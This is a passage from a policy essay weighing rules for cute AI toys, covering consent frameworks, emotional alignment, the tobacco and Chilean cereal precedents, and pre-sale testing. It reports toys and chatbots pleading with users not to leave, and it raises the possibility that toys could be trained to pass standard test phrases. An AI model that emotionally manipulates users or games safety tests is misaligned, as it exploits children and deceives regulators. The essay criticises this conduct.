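They want users or their guardians to give informed consent at every level, in a conversation that covers the machine's aims, its methods and the risks. By this standard, Miko 3's line about feeling sad is at Level 3, and no emergency justifies it. A robot's statement that it would be "very upset" if a patient skipped chemotherapy drugs is also at Level 3 but might be acceptable.

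The framework helps in judging pleas, but much less in judging cuteness. A silent robot with the eyes of a baby seal makes few claims, so it could be at Level 0 or 1 however strongly people respond to it. Babel and colleagues also think a single correction can move a machine down a level. A vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum can return to Level 1 by adding that it is only a robot and can't really love things. That seems too easy, since they also cite an argument that false beliefs about chatbots can undermine users' autonomy even when people know they are talking to one.

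Level 2 is also awkward when the users are children. A reading robot that says "I learn so much when you read to me!" may encourage a child to practise, but somebody eventually has to explain that it wasn't true. Babel and colleagues call this the problem of a "Santa Claus AI". They don't intend the framework as a set of rules, and they admit that it assumes designers mean well.

### Feelings that fit the machine

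In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) argue that an artificial entity's design, including its looks, should evoke feelings that suit its capacities and moral status, meaning how much it matters for its own sake. A sophisticated tool whose cute interface evokes deep empathy violates this principle by what they call overshooting. The opposite is undershooting, as when a being that deserves to be treated like a human has a design so bland that nobody cares about it. A design can also evoke the wrong kind of feeling, for instance if a machine laughs when it is in pain.

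The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo use the example of a machine with an expressive face and a label reading "I am not sentient" to show why a disclaimer may not be enough. A user might believe the label and still feel that someone is there. The philosophers consider this design flawed, though not necessarily wrong overall.

They also make an exception for fiction and role-play, which covers most of what children do with stuffed animals. A person can cry over a character in a game as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. The feelings become a problem when they lead to bad sacrifices, such as when a parent pays for luxury features on a chatbot while their children need emergency dental care. The exception allows much cute design, but it would not allow a toy that treats the end of a game as abandonment, because that plea affects the child outside the game.

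Applying the principle requires a view of the machine's moral status, and experts disagree about that. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designs should reflect the uncertainty. For example, a language model could explain why nobody knows whether it matters morally, and systems more likely to matter could have more features such as faces and voices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, is more cautious and advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer sentience from humanlike behaviour. It also discusses Schwitzgebel's separate proposal that developers avoid, as far as possible, building systems whose moral status is radically unclear.

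The cautious advice seems better for toys, because a face with huge, wet eyes can't convey that a machine has only a slight chance of being sentient. A sentence can explain this to an adult, but a child would probably not understand it.

Suppose a company runs the same model in the grey desk robot and the cute one. Whether or not the model can feel anything, bigger eyes don't give it any new capacity for joy or pain. So if owners feel far more for the cute robot, at least one of the two designs is misleading them. This doesn't show which design is misleading, or whether anyone acts on the feeling.

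Uncertainty about AI sentience is also a reason for lawmakers to review any ban on emotional appeals as the science changes, rather than make it permanent. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a sentient system that longs to live but can only display a message asking whether to delete the program, yes or no. A law that forbade all machines to express distress could one day prevent a sentient machine from expressing real distress. This argument does little to justify emotional appeals by a toy like Miko 3, which seemed to have almost no memory.

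### What harm do the critics describe?

The fact sheet for California's SB 867, hosted by Children Now, an advocacy group and sponsor of the bill, argues that young children are easier to manipulate because they cannot reliably tell AI from a human, and that they can't meaningfully consent to the use of their data. It adds that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, and that an update can change a toy's behaviour after a parent has bought it. It says a four-year pause would give the state time to modernise its safety rules.

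Its most serious example is a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. The case is a strong reason to keep such chatbots away from children. But the boy was not using a toy, and his case gives no reason to think that round cheeks or a squeaky voice would do similar harm.

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, raised broader objections in *What happens when the toy talks back?*. One is privacy, since a toy that PIRG tested kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking. Another is that an AI toy always complies and comforts, unlike real three-year-olds, so it is poor practice for dealing with them. A third is the worry that instant answers deprive children of the struggle that learning requires. Brookings says the goal is not to ban innovation, and asks for rules on data, on how toys respond to a child's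 emotions, and on whether they add to human relationships or replace them. In November 2026 it advised against buying the toys in *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season*, on the principle that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy".

Direct evidence of lasting harm is scarce. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe a review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI. Only about 5% of the research dealt with relationships and attachment. One of them also witnessed a small incident in which an AI toy ran low on power and told a five-year-old to find a charger, and the child began searching the house alone. Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that a toy should send the child to a trusted adult at such moments.

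Nearly all these harms would remain if the manufacturer put the same software in a grey box, which would still record the child, answer every question and ask for a charger. Cuteness probably matters indirectly, because a three-year-old is more likely to take a plush alien to bed than a grey box. On the third premise, though, the critics have a much stronger case against unsafe conversation than against a cute appearance.

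### The cartoon camel

Regulators have restricted appealing characters before. In the late 1980s, Camel began advertising its cigarettes with a cartoon camel called Joe. According to *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth*, youth-targeted campaigns of this kind increased both smoking and the companies' market share among young people. A 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 states banned cartoons in tobacco advertising, promotion, packaging and labelling, along with other marketing aimed at young people (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement*).

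Courts then had to decide what counted as a cartoon. The maker of Camel ran a magazine advertisement in which radios flew and speakers grew out of the ground. Courthouse News reports that courts in Ohio and Maine did not consider it a cartoon, but an appeals court in Washington did, because the scene depended on "suspension of the laws of nature". An Illinois court agreed with the Washington court about the magazine images but decided the campaign's video and website were not cartoons, partly because they had no "comically exaggerated features" (Illinois State Bar Association, *People v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, 2011).

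"Cute" would be even harder to define, because cuteness is a matter of degree. A regulator could use Glocker's measurements of infant faces to set a maximum width for a robot's eyes, but designers could comply and still make the robot cute with a head tilt, floppy movements or a higher voice. The limit might also rule out most dolls and teddy bears.

The companies found other ways to reach young people. ABC News reported in 2001 that advertising for youth brands in youth-oriented magazines rose from $56.4 million in 1995 to $59.6 million in 2000, despite the settlement. Researchers at the University of Chicago found that all three major companies selectively increased their targeting of young readers after the ban (UChicago Medicine, *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement*, 2002). The settlement also left out e-cigarettes. A 2013 billboard in Florida used a cartoon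 Santa to advertise them, according to the anti-smoking group ANSR.

Youth smoking nevertheless began a long decline. *Tobacco advertising, cross-over effects, and US adolescent progression* links the decline to the settlement and public health campaigns, and *Harmful Marketing* also credits higher taxes and programmes to help smokers quit. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much the cartoon ban contributed.

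The Joe Camel case also differs from that of toys in two ways. Researchers had already shown that cigarettes kill people and that marketing made young people more likely to start smoking, whereas the harm from cute robots is mostly hypothetical. And because Joe Camel was only an advertisement, removing him didn't change the cigarettes, while a toy's face is part of the product.

### Tony the Tiger in Chile

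In 2016 Chile banned child-directed marketing for foods that exceed limits on sugar, saturated fat, sodium or calories. The ban covers packaging and brands' own mascots, such as Tony the Tiger. Foods below the limits can keep their characters.

Mediano Stoltze, Reyes and colleagues photographed the cereals in six Santiago supermarkets before and after the law and counted the packages that used characters, games, gifts or other appeals to children (*Prevalence of Child-Directed Marketing on Breakfast Cereal Packages*, 2019).

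| Cereals | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Above a limit | 43% | 15% |
| Below every limit | 8% | 30% |
| All | 36% | 21% |

The law seems to have worked as intended on the cereals it covered, though 15% of them still appealed to children about half a year later. But cartoon appeals became more common on the other cereals, and the share of all packages with a character fell only from 30% to 21%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The study compared two sets of packages, so it can't show whether companies moved their mascots to healthier cereals or changed the recipes to keep them. However, the share of cereals above a limit fell from 79% to 59%, and *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* confirms that companies reformulated food after the law.

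Families also bought less of the regulated food. Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, followed the purchases of 2,844 households. In the law's third year, these households bought 36.8% less sugar from regulated products than expected from earlier trends. The study can't isolate the effect of removing mascots such as the tiger, because Chile had also introduced black warning labels and banned these foods from schools. Some of the results also changed when the team used a shorter period to estimate the trend.

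Chile's law restricted appealing characters only on foods high in a measured hazard such as sugar, which gave companies a reason to make healthier cereal. Lawmakers could similarly let an AI toy keep its big eyes if it passed tests on privacy, unsuitable content and how it handles goodbyes. Unhealthy attachment would be harder to test for than sugar because nobody has a unit for measuring it. A toy's software may also change after the test, unlike a cereal.

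### Comparing the remedies

The fourth premise depends on which rule a legislature has in mind.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on appearance | Cute faces and bodies, even on machines that never talk | A plea from a grey box | Harmless dolls, pets and care robots, and disputes about what is cute |
| Ban on emotional appeals tied to leaving or paying | "Please don't go", or a cartoon puppy that looks sad about a refused purchase | Attachment that grows without any plea | Few, with exceptions for stories and emergencies |
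| Ban on a product class | All the risks of those products, including unknown ones | The same software on a phone | Safe and useful products |
| Disclosure | False beliefs about the machine | Feelings that survive the truth | Few |
| Testing before sale | Faults that appear in a trial | Slow harms and later updates | Fees and delays, especially for small companies |

The more a rule costs, the more evidence it needs. Let *p* be the probability that a cue is harmful, *H* the total harm if it is, *s* the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. On average, the rule does more good than harm if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, so *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*).

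Suppose, with invented figures, that each cue would do 100 units of harm if it is harmful, and that any rule would prevent only half of that harm because companies would find ways around it. If the downsides of banning chatbots from pleading with users not to leave amount to 2 units, the ban is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If the downsides of limiting cute looks amount to 40 units, the probability would have to exceed 80%. Someone who thinks the pleas are wrong in themselves would not need this calculation to support banning them.

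**Limits on appearance** are the hardest remedy to justify. The evidence for the first three premises is weakest for looks, and courts could spend a long time on definitions, as they did in the tobacco cases. A broad limit could also prohibit the robot seal Paro, whose benefits are modest but probably real for some residents. A narrower rule might forbid only looks that misrepresent a specific risk. For example, it could require home robots to show a light whenever their cameras are on, without restricting how their faces look.

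**A ban on emotional appeals tied to leaving or paying** would be much easier to justify. A company loses little if its robot has to accept a goodbye, as the teddy bear Kumma did in PIRG's tests. The rule could also be clearer than New York's list of unsafe features, which Justine Gluck criticised for its broad and undefined terms. Lawmakers could list specific moments, such as when a user says goodbye, declines a purchase or cancels a subscription, and forbid products from displaying sadness, fear, loneliness or hurt in response.

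This wording would still miss the line that kept Jessie's users longest, a promise of "one more thing", because that line relies on curiosity. A duty to end the conversation after the first clear goodbye would cover it too, and an inspector could check compliance without classifying emotions. The duty would need an exception for people in danger, such as someone who says goodbye because they intend to kill themselves. Neither rule would stop a child from becoming attached to a toy that never pleads.

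**A ban on a product class** covers risks that nobody has identified yet, which is its main attraction when the users are three years old. The libertarian Reason Foundation opposed California's ban in a March 2026 comment to legislators, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*. Its best argument is that the ban treats toys with content filters and parental controls the same as toys without them, so companies have no reason to compete on safety. For example, California will ban FoloToy's improved Kumma bear along with the toys that failed PIRG's later tests.

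The foundation also warned that the bill could cover tutoring tools that involve play, and objected to its age limit of 18. Legislators later lowered the limit to 16, which partly addresses these objections. The foundation's argument that foreign companies will continue anyway is weaker, because they can't legally sell the toys in California either. They could still gain experience elsewhere, though.

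Children Now expects the state to use the four years to write better rules, while the Reason Foundation expects lawmakers to be no closer to a framework in 2031 than they are now. A pause achieves little unless somebody studies the toys during it, and a ban on sales makes it harder to observe ordinary families using them. Families also lose the chance to buy the toys in the meantime. In Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying AI toys, and many hoped the toys would help their children learn.

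The case for a class ban is strongest for the youngest children, who understand least about the machine and can't use a warning. Schwitzgebel and Sebo tentatively suggest that a state might let companies sell emotionally misleading AI to adults if it is clearly labeled but prohibit its sale to children, much as it does with tobacco and alcohol. That argument supports a ban on toys that mislead children, which is narrower than a ban on all toys that converse.

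**Disclosure** is cheap, but cute design may weaken it. *Objective understanding of front of pack warning labels among Mexican children*, a randomised experiment with children aged 6 to 13, found that warning labels helped them identify unhealthy food but that cartoon characters on the packet may make the labels harder for them to understand. Canada is introducing a warning symbol without restricting the characters. *Policy gap* found that 51.1% of breakfast cereals with child-appealing packaging would need the symbol, compared with 14.6% of other cereals, so children may often see a warning and a friendly animal on the same box. A toy that says "I am a robot" in a baby's voice could have the same problem. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to address the notice to parents and print it where they will see it before buying.

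**Testing before sale** fits the uncertainty best because it produces evidence as well as enforcing a standard. Testers could say goodbye to a toy hundreds of times and count how often it pleads with them to stay. If a toy pleads after 1% of goodbyes, 300 trials have a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Testers would have to repeat the test after major software updates. They would also need to vary the wording, because companies might train their toys to behave well on the standard phrases.

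A legislature could combine such tests with a class ban by exempting any toy that passes. Companies would then have the incentive that the Reason Foundation wants, and untested toys could not be sold, as Children Now wants. The law would not limit how cute the toys could look. The tests would cover recording, explicit content and goodbyes fairly well, but a few weeks of laboratory testing could not show how a child will feel about the toy after two years.
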